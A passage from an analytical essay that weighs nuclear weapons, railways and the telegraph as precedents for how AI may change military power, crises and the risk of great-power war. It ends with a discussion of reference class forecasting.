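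The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raises a different problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). States can count a rival's chips and data centres, but progress may come from better algorithms, which they can't see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that cost much less than its American counterparts, and senior US officials said it surprised them. The early nuclear age was easier to monitor. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, though according to the Modern War Institute some American officials still refused to believe it.

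False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one in 20 large AI build-ups is a real attempt at dominance, and spies judge 90 per cent of both the real and the harmless ones correctly. Of 1,000 build-ups, 50 would be real, and spies would flag 45 of them. They would also flag 95 of the 950 harmless ones. About two-thirds of the 140 alarms would therefore be false, and each false alarm could lead to an attack on an ordinary data centre.

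Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes war more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM at least comes with proposals for inspection. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion could finish within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it takes months to years in most projections, and that threats can work without exact limits. For example, the United States has never specified how large a cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has shut down its power grid.

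It is also hard to keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became highly resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect such protection to take a long time and to slow a project down. But *Superintelligence Strategy* also says that AI companies should guard their models against theft by terrorists. Its plan therefore requires laboratories that are secure against terrorists but not against the Chinese or American government, and it is unclear how long that could last.

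In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that AI deterrence could be as reliable as nuclear deterrence, partly because a victim may not know who sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja say this misunderstands MAIM, which relies on acting first and not on retaliation, and they compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That answers the objection, but it also moves MAIM into a different reference class, preventive attacks on weapons programmes. Forty years without a superpower war are then poor evidence that MAIM would be stable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a regime of threatened sabotage as a possible default, but with considerable uncertainty about whether it is likely or would be stable.

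### What researchers take from nuclear history

MAIM is one of many attempts to apply lessons from nuclear weapons to AI. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works on AI that drew explicitly on nuclear history or theory. She screened titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up reference lists. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth, as well as works that made no recommendations, and kept 43.

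The 43 works cover four problem areas. Some study the early years, when scientists knew a bomb was possible and tried to control it. Others borrow ideas about strategy and deterrence, as MAIM does. A third group examines international agreements and institutions as possible models, above all the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The newest group covers domestic safety rules and draws on the regulation of nuclear power stations and the law on who pays for accidents.

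Hatz finds that comparing AI to nuclear weapons can be useful even if the two technologies aren't closely alike. For example, some proposals call for an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Critics object that inspectors can weigh uranium but can't easily monitor software that changes every month. Hatz considers this a useful lesson because the comparison revealed what an AI inspectorate would lack.

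Hatz's selection favours this conclusion, because a writer who thought nuclear history held no lessons for AI would probably make no recommendations from it and so would not be among the 43. Hatz also found that the works used the nuclear case to mean different things, including the wartime race, the Cold War, arms treaties and reactor safety. Saying that AI is like nuclear weapons therefore does not specify a reference class.

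### Four nuclear precedents

The race to build the bomb ran from 1938 to 1945. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people, most of them building and running plants to make uranium and plutonium. The project suggests that a determined government can turn a scientific discovery into a weapon within a few years if it pays for the industry. Secrecy did not preserve the lead for long. The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to stop publishing on fission, with limited or ambiguous success, and Soviet spies later got into the project. The philosopher Toby Ord, one of the writers Hatz reviews, concludes that rival AI teams would stay close behind the leader even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory. Fear of a German bomb started the race, but work continued after Allied investigators found by late 1944 that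 Germany was nowhere near having one.

From 1945 to 1949 the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. The only two uses of atomic bombs in war came in the first weeks of that monopoly, and a speaker on CFR's podcast *The AI Trilemma* takes this as a sign that such weapons are more dangerous when only one country has them. But the monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948, when the Americans had about 50 bombs and the Soviets had none. To give its holder control, the "strategic monopoly" that Hendrycks and colleagues fear would have to be far more complete than the only nuclear monopoly on record.

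The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) thinks the world is entering a similar period. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, he points to Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. China had no equivalent, and Ferguson fears it might respond by taking control of the Taiwan Strait and with it the factories that make nearly all the most advanced chips. But Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to 18 months, whereas the Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb. In August, Daniel Francis (2026) reported in *Palladium Magazine* that Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had performed about as well as Anthropic's Fable on standard tests. A monopoly as short as Anthropic expected gives its holder little time to exploit it and gives a rival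 less reason to risk war.

The United States also proposed the Baruch Plan during its nuclear monopoly. The plan was one of several ideas that would normally have seemed extreme but that governments seriously considered between 1944 and 1951. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one account that Hatz reports, it did so because the plan looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. If this is the right precedent, China will reject any AI agreement that preserves an American lead.

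Ferguson predicts that China will want to negotiate because it is behind and therefore vulnerable, but by his own account the Soviets would not discuss limits until they had caught up. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American think tank, agrees that China wants an agreement partly because it is behind, but expects it to cheat, as the paper says Germany did under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union did under nuclear arms control.

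By the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher on nuclear strategy, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that the usual view of this period is that disputes between nuclear states depend less on which side has more weapons or a stronger economy than on which is willing to run a higher risk. If AI leaves each side able to destroy the other, even a large lead will have limited value, because no advantage in logistics or drones makes it safe to corner a nuclear power. This precedent predicts dangerous crises, such as the one over Cuba in 1962, but no war between the leading states.

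The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the most hopeful precedent. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. According to the account Hatz reports, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other states from getting the weapons. It also relied on controlling uranium and plutonium. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, but they give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and people can copy a trained model without using more chips to train it again. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers) that the comparison fails mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology.

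### Did nuclear weapons reduce war?

The superpowers never fought each other directly, and many people credit nuclear weapons. The political scientist Robert Rauchhaus tested this in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), using hundreds of thousands of yearly observations of pairs of states from 1885 to 2000. He compared pairs in which neither, one or both states had nuclear weapons, allowing for other influences such as distance and alliances. Pairs with one nuclear state were more likely to fight. When both states had nuclear weapons, war was much less likely, although smaller clashes continued.

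Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined the earlier estimate, which implied that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war with each other, in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015). In their own analysis, such pairs were not significantly less likely to go to war. Pairs with only one nuclear state did not have more wars, but they did have more low-level conflict, apparently because states widen their interests once they have the bomb.

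The huge number arose because Rauchhaus's data contained no war between two nuclear states. His model's fit therefore kept improving as the estimated chance of war for such pairs approached zero. Bell and Miller used a method suited to outcomes that are absent or very rare in one group. They also argued for counting the 1999 Kargil fighting between India and Pakistan as a war, which the earlier data had not done. Including that one war is enough to rule out an effect in the millions.

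The absence of war between nuclear states is weak evidence that the bomb prevented it, as a rough calculation shows. Counting every pair of nuclear states once for each year gives about 800 pair-years between 1949 and 2000. If these states would have fought on average once every 1,000 pair-years without the bomb, there would still have been a 45 per cent chance of no war in 800. Similarly, if rivals like the two superpowers normally fought once in 50 years on average, they would have had a 43 per cent chance of staying at peace for the 42 years from 1949 to 1991.

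Bell and Miller's result is compatible with nuclear weapons having reduced war a lot, a little or not at all. Carlisle Rainey's *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models* (2016) uses the same case to show that the size of the estimate depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. Most historians would add evidence from outside the statistics, such as the caution Kennedy and Khrushchev showed during the Cuban missile crisis. That evidence makes some pacifying effect likely, but forecasters should not apply the effect to AI as if its size had been measured.

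### The argument in 2026

Much of the dispute in 2026 has been about policy and doesn't settle how AI will affect war and world power. Gibbons criticizes the nuclear comparison but finds it useful on one point. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a powerful model. But a missile does its damage within the hour, while the harm from a model comes later, through the people who use it. Gibbons quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay on the trouble with the nuclear–AI analogy, which argues that nuclear history contains nothing like the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve.

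In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), Christopher LaRoche, a scholar of international relations, and Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, discuss the lessons of eighty years of nuclear governance. They think governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks, as they say it was with nuclear weapons. Panda is more optimistic about borrowing methods from nuclear governance, and in *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026) recommends preparing the technical work on inspections now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely.

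In *Foreign Policy*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) prefers comparing AI to nuclear weapons over comparing it to electrification. He argues that AI and nuclear weapons both bring systemic risks, and that brinkmanship and inadequate institutions marked the early years of both. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, worries that such parallels are too comforting, because people who invoke the nuclear arms race already know that governments managed it. His warning to forecasters is fair, since nobody in 1950 could have counted the Cold War as a case that ended peacefully.

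In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, the political scientist Paul Bracken (2026) argues that AI will change what nuclear weapons can do. He is often grouped with the defenders of the nuclear analogy, but his argument could be true even if electricity is the better model for AI's other effects. Missiles on trucks and submarines survive by moving and hiding, and AI that combines data from satellites, drones and hacked phones can help to find them. A state that could find all of a rival's missiles might be able to strike first without facing retaliation. Partly for this reason, Bracken expects the next 15 years to become more dangerous, though he also thinks that no technological advantage lasts long. AI can also help the side that is hiding, according to the Modern War Institute article, for example by running underwater drones that imitate a submarine.

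### Answers to the five questions

1. Military strength changes within months or a few years, but only after a threshold. The bomb's seven-year schedule, counted from the deep learning breakthroughs of 2012, would end in 2019, when nothing comparable happened, so holders of this view have to start the clock at a later event, such as AI research that runs without people. Their forecast is conditional on that event and gives no date for it.

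2. Gaps open suddenly and then close among a few states. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States, Britain after seven and China after 19. Most states never did. On this pattern the United States and China end up close together and far ahead of nearly everyone else.

3. The chance of great-power war rises while one state approaches a decisive lead and its rivals can still prevent it. It falls later if the leading states remain able to destroy each other. Neither effect comes with a usable number, because the first has never run its course between great powers and the statistics on the second allow almost any size.

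4. Crises become harder to stop. Under MAIM a state may have to decide quickly, on poor evidence, whether to attack a data centre, and its rival may not know who was responsible. The Cold War suggests that leaders can step back from such crises, although they had clearer warning of what the other side was doing.

5. States can limit AI by agreement, but probably not while one of them hopes to win. The Baruch Plan failed under the American monopoly, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after Hiroshima, when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. A forecaster who relies on this precedent should expect agreements to restrict the spread of the most dangerous systems to other states long before the leaders give up their own.

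## AI as railways and the telegraph: speed, mobilisation and crises

The railway and the telegraph let governments act faster. By 1870 a well-organised state could put several hundred thousand men on its frontier within three weeks, and by 1900 a foreign minister could send an order to a distant embassy and often have an answer the same day. Some historians think this also left leaders less time to stop a war. People who take this history as the model for AI expect that time to shrink again, from days to minutes. Unlike Hendrycks and others who favour the nuclear comparison, they don't have to assume that AI will pass a threshold and give one state a decisive lead. Existing software could shorten the time that much if governments rely on it to judge whether they are under attack.

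### Prussia in 1866 and 1870

Mobilisation means calling up reservists, equipping them and moving them to where they will fight. Before the railway, soldiers walked, and feeding them was harder than moving them. An army took its food from the farmland it crossed, so a large army had to keep marching or go hungry. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) argue in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* that an army of millions would soon have starved.

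Prussia demonstrated the difference in two wars. In 1866 it could send troops towards Austrian territory on five railway lines, while Austria had one main line north from Vienna. Prussia began mobilising later but was ready sooner, and it won in seven weeks. In 1870 it again mobilised faster than its opponent and defeated France. Derrick, in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*, a talk for Britain's National Archives, says Prussia had 462,000 men on the frontier against 270,000 French. France also had railways and a large army, but it planned so poorly that some 100,000 of its men straggled behind.

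The advantage of railways shrank once the troops left the trains. According to HistoryNet, armies in both wars mobilised faster than they could be supplied. Food and ammunition piled up at the depots because wagons could not carry them forward fast enough, and French fortresses such as Toul and Metz had important lines within range of their guns. Prussian soldiers resorted to foraging, as Napoleon's had. Railways therefore sped up the start of a war more than the fighting that followed, so this precedent is most informative about crises.

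Other governments copied Prussia. Derrick reports that the length of track in Europe tripled between 1870 and 1914. He also quotes the historian Martin van Creveld's estimate that a double line could carry 12 trains a day in 1870 and 60 by 1914. Mitchell (1992), in *The Great Train Race*, thinks that Franco-German railway competition may have mattered more than the famous naval race between Britain and Germany. In his view, railways clearly sped up the rivalry, though they may not have led directly to war.

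### How much railways explain the size of armies

Onorato and colleagues measured the railway's effect on army size. They collected figures for 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and studied the 443 cases in which they had a figure for a year when the country was at war.

| Century | Average army in wartime | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
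| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Their regressions compare each country with its own average, so lasting differences such as Russia's size do not distort the result. They first tested for a change in army size after 1789, 1859 and 1970. They found none after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution and its nationalism with creating the mass army. After 1859, armies were about 2 million men larger on average. They chose 1859 because Pratt (1915), in *The Rise of Rail-Power in War and Conquest 1833-1914*, treats France's Italian campaign of that year as the first major military use of railways. After 1970, roughly when effective cruise missiles arrived, armies were about 1.2 million men smaller.

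Much else changed after 1859, so they added the length of each country's railway track to the regression. Every extra 1,000 kilometres was associated with about 44,000 more wartime troops, or 32,000 to 35,000 after they controlled for population, income, literacy, democracy and trends over time. With track included, the jump after 1859 fell from 2 million men to about 220,000, which is too small to distinguish from chance. On this measure, track accounts for about nine-tenths of the jump.

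Track explains less of the rise in the share of the population under arms. That share was 2.1 percentage points higher after 1859, and when Onorato and colleagues include track, 1.2 points of the increase remain and are still statistically significant. In a wider sample of 60 countries since 1816, another 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with only 7,000 to 11,000 more troops, rather than 44,000.

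States that wanted big armies might also have built more railways, which would make railways look more important to army size than they were. Onorato and colleagues respond by citing the economist Dan Bogart, who found that governments expecting war tended to take over their railways but, with a few exceptions, did not lay more track. They also compare the British army with the British navy, since trains carry soldiers but do little for ships at sea. Between 1813 and 1917 the navy grew by a little over 150 per cent and the army by 1,231 per cent. Some of that gap must reflect the kind of war Britain was fighting in 1917, but the evidence as a whole makes a large effect of railways on army size very likely. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), the journal version, reaches the same conclusion.

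This is better evidence than most historical comparisons offer, but a forecaster who knows only that AI will speed up movement and communication still can't tell from it whether armies will grow. Onorato and colleagues think that better transport and communications enlarged armies for a century and then, through precision weapons, shrank them. The second half of that argument is weaker, because the association between cruise missiles and army size disappears when they leave out the two world wars.

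### Did timetables cause the First World War?

Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, a month after a young Bosnian Serb shot the heir to its throne. Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July and Germany on 1 August, and by 4 August five great powers were at war. The British historian A. J. P. Taylor, quoted by Derrick, thought the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". Staff officers had spent years planning how to move millions of conscripts, and nobody could improvise a replacement for those plans. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia was ready, so once Russia began mobilising, Germany had little time to attack France.

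Officials at the time talked as if Taylor were right. According to a conversation quoted in *Russian mobilization*, Russia's senior officers had concluded that calling up only the thirteen corps facing Austria would disrupt the system for calling up everyone else. On 1 August the Kaiser briefly hoped that Britain would keep France out of the war, and asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that this was impossible.

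The railways were less rigid than these men made out. Germany had no current plan for a main attack in the east because its General Staff had stopped updating one in 1913. Hermann von Staabs, a former head of its railway section, later wrote a book to prove that the railways could have turned much of the army round. On the evening of 29 July the tsar cancelled general mobilisation after a telegram from the Kaiser, then gave way to his ministers and generals the next day. *War Planning* describes the plans of 1914 as constantly revised, with anxious officers making last-minute reversals. Germany was the only power for which mobilisation meant immediate war, because its plan sent troops into Luxembourg and Belgium at once. French and Russian troops could have waited behind their frontiers.

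In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a forum of historians and political scientists, Marc Trachtenberg accepts part of the timetable argument. Russia decided on secret preparations on 24 and 25 July, knowing the risk, and German intelligence noticed. On 28 July Moltke warned that Germany's position was getting worse by the day. At three in the morning on 30 July, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, demanded that Austria accept a negotiated solution. Britain was also pressing for mediation. Russia's general mobilisation cut these efforts short. Some argue that it wrecked a possible settlement, and Trachtenberg finds that argument powerful and largely correct.

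He objects that the same military measures had produced the negotiations. Until 29 July German leaders thought Russia was bluffing. Bethmann changed course when he learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria, which convinced him that the danger was real. A government that moves its army shows that it may fight, which gives its rival a reason to compromise but also to strike first. Nobody can predict which reason will prevail. On this account leaders were taking risks that they broadly understood, and the timetable story has lasted partly because it excuses them.

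Dale Copeland, another contributor to the forum, goes further. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to any settlement because it expected Russia to become too strong, and that the order of the mobilisations is therefore a distraction. Stephen Schuker, also a contributor, broadly agrees about German responsibility but thinks the Russian threat was hypothetical. If Copeland is right, slower trains would have changed the date and course of the war more than its likelihood.

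### The railways that Russia had not yet built

Military spending by the six European great powers rose by about half between 1908 and 1913, according to *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914* (Stevenson, 2016). New technology contributed little to this rise, and equipment probably took less than a quarter of the continental armies' budgets. States were mostly competing to have more trained men ready sooner. Stevenson dates the start of the land arms race to 1910, when Russia reorganised its army to reach wartime strength faster. *War by timetable?* (Stevenson, 1999) covers the railway race before 1914.

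In 1913 France and Russia agreed on a programme of railway building that by 1917–18 would let Russia move its divisions to the front up to 30 per cent faster. This alarmed Berlin because Germany's whole plan depended on having time to concentrate on France before Russia was ready, and even a moderate gain in Russian speed could almost halve that time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Germany needs 15 days to be ready and Russia needs 40, which gives Germany 25 days to concentrate on France. If Russia cuts its time by 30 per cent, to 28 days, Germany has only 13.

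Most of those railways did not yet exist in July 1914, but they could still add to the pressure for war, because German generals who expected their plan to stop working by 1917 had a reason to fight sooner. Stevenson finds no conclusive evidence that Germany rearmed in order to start a war, although he thinks its leaders were considering the option from at least 1912. Fear of how fast a rival would be able to mobilise in three years fits the evidence for 1914 better than an inability to stop a mobilisation already under way.

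Stevenson also compares the race of 1910–14 with two earlier ones. The race of the late 1860s ended in the Franco-Prussian War, but the one between 1887 and 1893 settled into a fairly stable balance with both sides better armed. The continental powers had railways and mobilisation plans in all three periods, so these alone cannot explain why two of the races ended in war.

Beliefs about railways also mattered. Van Evera's *Cult of the Offensive* (1984) describes how Europeans came to expect that attackers would have the advantage and that wars would be short, largely ignoring the lessons of the American Civil War. An army that expects to win by attacking first has much more to lose from a few days' delay. The political scientist Keir Lieber has tested whether railways actually favoured attack.

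The timetable story seems to have made President Kennedy more careful during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Shortly before the crisis, he had read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August*, in which military schedules force reluctant leaders into war. The National Interest's *The Great War* calls her interpretation mistaken but of considerable value in that crisis. Its value to Kennedy does not make this bad explanation of 1914 a good basis for estimating a probability.

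### The telegraph and the peace it was supposed to bring

When the first transatlantic telegraph cable began working in August 1858, President James Buchanan told Queen Victoria that he hoped it would be a bond of perpetual peace. The journalists Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick wrote that year that old hostilities could not survive such a means of exchanging thoughts. People had in mind the events of June 1812, when Britain announced the repeal of the trade restrictions that most angered the United States, and Congress declared war two days later, before the news could cross the ocean.

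The cable failed within weeks, and a lasting one opened only in 1866. A crisis between those dates seemed to support the opposite conclusion. In November 1861 an American warship stopped the British steamer *Trent* and seized two Confederate envoys. The news took almost three weeks to reach London. The British cabinet drafted an angry reply, Prince Albert softened it, and it took more than two weeks to reach Washington by ship. By the time President Lincoln's government had to answer, American excitement had cooled, and the government released the envoys.

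David Nickles uses both episodes in *Under the Wire* (2003), his history of the telegraph and diplomacy. He finds that the telegraph tended to speed up crises, leaving less time for reflection and for public anger to fade. It also reduced diplomats' autonomy. An envoy who had to wait weeks for instructions could use the delay to calm a quarrel or, just as easily, to make it worse. Once the telegraph linked envoys to the capital, ministers could make the decisions themselves. The British ambassador Sir Horace Rumbold complained in 1902 that the telegraph had demoralised men who previously had to act on their own.

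The cost of telegrams slowed this change, because it kept foreign ministries from sending every instruction by wire. In 1866, one coded message from the US secretary of state to Paris cost nearly $20,000.

Delay may have contributed to war in 1812, although the Americans went on fighting over other grievances after they heard of the British concession, and it probably helped to prevent war in 1861. These two crises don't show how often delay helps. Within a single week in July 1914, the telegraph both hastened and slowed the move to war. Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to answer an ultimatum and then declared war by telegram, but a telegram also persuaded the tsar to cancel his mobilisation for a night. Nickles's evidence supports the fairly modest forecast that faster messages leave less time to correct a mistake, and that the result then depends more on what leaders want.

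### Mackinder's forecast and Herrera's comparison

The geographer Halford Mackinder used the railway to forecast the balance of power. In a lecture to the Royal Geographical Society on 25 January 1904, he argued that sea powers had long held an advantage because ships could go round Europe and Asia faster than anyone could cross them by land. He thought railways were ending that advantage. He expected them to cover Asia early in the twentieth century and to let whoever held the interior, which then meant Russia, use its vast resources and strike in any direction. If Germany allied itself with Russia, he argued, a world empire would be within reach.

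The first test came two weeks later, when Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur. Russia supplied its army over the Trans-Siberian Railway, a single track several thousand miles long that still had a gap at Lake Baikal. The line eventually delivered several hundred thousand men, but Russia lost the war, and it collapsed in 1917 during the First World War. Mackinder's argument looked much better after 1945, when the Soviet Union dominated the interior and half of Europe, and American strategists borrowed his ideas. Yet Soviet power rested largely on heavy industry and later on nuclear weapons, and the richer alliance that outlasted it depended on the sea. Ships still carry about 80 per cent of world trade by volume.

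Mackinder gave no date or probability, so his forecast is hard to score exactly. He correctly picked out a future great power but seems to have been mostly wrong about why it would be powerful. He assumed one technology would improve while the others stayed nearly fixed. Leo Amery, a journalist and later a British cabinet minister, replied at the same meeting that people would one day travel by air as well, and that the successful powers would then be those with the strongest industry and science, wherever they were. Amery's forecast has held up better, and it is close to what Ding and Dafoe now argue about AI.

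The political scientist Geoffrey Herrera questions the assumption behind Mackinder's method, that a technology arises outside international politics and then affects states. His book *Technology and International Transformation* (2006) compares the railway with the atomic bomb, both of which were shaped by international politics before they changed it. The railway began as a British commercial invention, and it changed the balance of power only after German states had adopted it and the Prussian army had spent decades learning to use it. The bomb depended on an international community of physicists, many of whom had fled Nazi persecution to Britain and the United States, and on an American government willing to pay for enormous factories during a war.

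This makes any rate based on such cases harder to interpret. If rivalry leads states both to develop a technology and to fight, wars will follow the technology even if it does not cause them. The same problem applies to chips and data centres, which governments are paying for partly because they already fear one another.

### AI and the decision to use force

People who compare AI with 1914 mostly do so to warn about speed. Henry Kissinger told *The Economist* in 2023 that relations between the United States and China resembled those between the powers before the First World War, and he thought the rapid progress of AI gave the two countries only five to ten years to find a way to live together. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, warns of a "flash war", in which opposing machines react to each other faster than people can intervene.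 He bases the idea on the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a collapse in American share prices that lasted only minutes. In *War by train timetable*, Ham compares sending the first train in 1914 to pushing the nuclear button, though the train led to war within days and the button would do so almost immediately.

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe two ways existing AI could affect the decision to go to war. The first is automated self-defence. Underwater or aerial drones from two countries might meet and escalate, or a system might respond to a cyberattack without waiting for an order. The second is decision support, in which software predicts what an enemy will do or recommends a response, and people make the final choice. Erskine and Miller consider more direct use of AI in such decisions imminent and inevitable. They point out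 that American AI companies already sell to this market. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI and the arms maker Anduril promised to help military staff make faster and more accurate decisions under pressure.

Erskine and Miller worry more about deference to AI than about speed. People tend to trust what a computer tells them, and the fluent language of current models may lead officials to credit the software with judgement that Erskine and Miller think it lacks. Leaders might then treat the system as responsible for the decision. Trachtenberg's complaint about the timetable story is very similar. Leaders in 1914 could blame the railway schedule for a choice they had made, just as a future leader could blame a model's recommendation.

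The analogy fails in several ways. Railway plans were rigid because officers had to coordinate thousands of trains by hand, and the main defence of Moltke's refusal to change the plan is that nobody could redo a year's work overnight. AI is good at this kind of planning. A general staff with a capable system could produce a new deployment plan in an hour, so a leader who wanted to hold back would have more options than the Kaiser did. On Taylor's theory, AI should therefore make wars caused by rigid mobilisation plans less likely.

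The telegraph also moved decisions towards the capital, giving a minister in 1900 control over a distant ambassador. Automated defence moves decisions away from the capital, because a president whose drones may fire autonomously loses some control over distant forces. Decision support is more like the telegraph, since it brings more information to the centre and creates an expectation of a quick answer.

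Mobilisation was also slow and visible enough to serve as a signal. Bethmann had time to learn of Russia's partial mobilisation, reconsider and write to Vienna. If a state switches its air defences to automatic, its rival may not notice, in which case the switch can't persuade the rival to negotiate. An exchange that takes seconds also leaves no time to reconsider. Automation therefore keeps the danger Trachtenberg describes without the chance to signal and negotiate. This applies only where machines can act without permission, and governments can decide how widely to allow that.

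### Answers to the five questions

1. Military strength changes after a few decades, and then a crisis reveals the change within weeks. The first railway to run regular passenger trains between two cities by steam opened in 1830, 29 years before the Italian campaign and 36 before Prussia's victory over Austria. Counted from the deep learning breakthroughs of 2012, those intervals end in 2041 and 2048. Decision support could arrive much sooner, because it needs no new track.

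2. Gaps open in favour of the state that organises itself best and close as rivals copy it. France had railways in 1870 and lost, but by 1914 it could mobilise quickly enough to help stop the German advance. Mackinder's failure is a reason to doubt forecasts that one type of country, such as the one with the most land or data, will keep the lead.

3. The chance of great-power war rises when one side's plans depend on being faster and it expects to lose that advantage soon. It need not rise otherwise. Europe's great powers fought no war against one another on the continent between 1871 and 1914, while their railways grew throughout. Nobody has worked out how much railways added to the risk in 1914, and historians who agree on the dates still disagree about whether Germany wanted the war.

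4. Crises become harder to stop, and this is the forecast that the precedent supports best. The *Trent* affair and July 1914 both suggest that a few days can matter. The effect should be largest where machines may use force without asking, and smaller where AI only advises, because leaders can still choose to wait.

5. States are unlikely to limit the technology itself. Twenty European states agreed in 1865 on common rules for connecting their telegraphs, and none on restricting them. A convention of 1884 protected undersea cables but left countries at war free to cut them, and Britain cut Germany's on 5 August 1914. The Treaty of Versailles banned works for mobilisation in the Rhineland, but the victors imposed that on a defeated Germany and it lasted less than twenty years. Rules about particular decisions look more achievable. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans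 should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, although they set up no means of checking.

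## Counting many cases instead of choosing one precedent

Electricity, the atomic bomb and railways lead to different forecasts about AI and war, and a forecaster who picks one of them relies on a single case. A forecaster can instead start with many cases, count how often the outcome happened, and only then consider what is special about AI. Researchers have tested parts of this method, mostly on disputes such as strikes and takeovers and on political events less than a year away.

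### Reference class forecasting

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) retell a story about Daniel Kahneman to show how much a forecast can change when an expert has to think about past cases. Kahneman was on a team designing a course for Israeli high schools. He asked each member how long the team would need to prepare a proposal for the Ministry of Education, and the guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a colleague with long experience of such work to think of similar teams. The colleague replied that about 40 per cent of them had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

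Kahneman and Tversky had set out a procedure for doing this in 1977. It has five steps:

1. Choose a class of past cases that resemble the present one and have known outcomes.
2. Find the average outcome and how widely the outcomes vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the present case.
4. Judge how well such estimates have predicted outcomes before.
5. Move the estimate towards the class average, and move it further if the record in step 4 is poor.

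The first step involves Venn's trade-off between a class that closely resembles the case and one large enough to give steady figures. *The outside view* quotes Lovallo and Kahneman's 2003 remark that identifying the right class takes "both art and science".

Kahneman and Tversky also correct the width of the range around a forecast. If intuitive estimates correlate with outcomes at ρ, the range for one case should be √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the whole class. With ρ = 0.4 the factor is 0.92, so a forecaster with some insight may narrow the range by only 8 per cent. People narrow it much more. When they give ranges that they are 98 per cent sure contain the true value, it typically falls outside more than a quarter of the time.

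The atomic bomb took seven years from the discovery of fission to its first use, and electricity took about 70 to transform armed forces. If these were the ends of the range for a whole class of technologies, a forecaster could justify a five-year window for AI only if their forecasts had a correlation above 0.99 with actual outcomes, and no one forecasts technology that well.

The Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg brought the method into transport planning. The Wikipedia article *Reference class forecasting* describes a three-step version for projects: find similar past projects, work out how their results were distributed, and place the new project in that distribution. In 2004 the British government used Flyvbjerg's records of cost overruns to set standard additions to budgets. A planner willing to accept a one-in-five chance of overspending on a railway had to add 57 per cent to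 the budget.

According to the same article, cost engineers in oil, mining and chemicals have long checked new estimates against completed projects. Building projects suit this method because there are many of them, they finish within a few years, planners can measure every overrun as a percentage of the budget, and one project's overrun has little effect on the next. Inventions on the scale of electricity have none of these advantages.

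Kahneman and Tversky thought that directly relevant data were always missing in long-term forecasting. To forecast England's share of the world market for personalised urban transport in the year 2000, they suggested starting with its current share of the markets for various technologies and adjusting for the country's long-term trend. This provides a reference class, but the adjustment is itself a long-term forecast. They said that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure.

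### Structured analogies

Most conflicts have no equivalent of Flyvbjerg's records, so people forecast them by analogy. Green and Armstrong suspected that forecasters stop looking once they find an analogy that supports their forecast. American officials who approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, relied on the British port of Milford Haven as the most comparable site. Critics objected that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to prove it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

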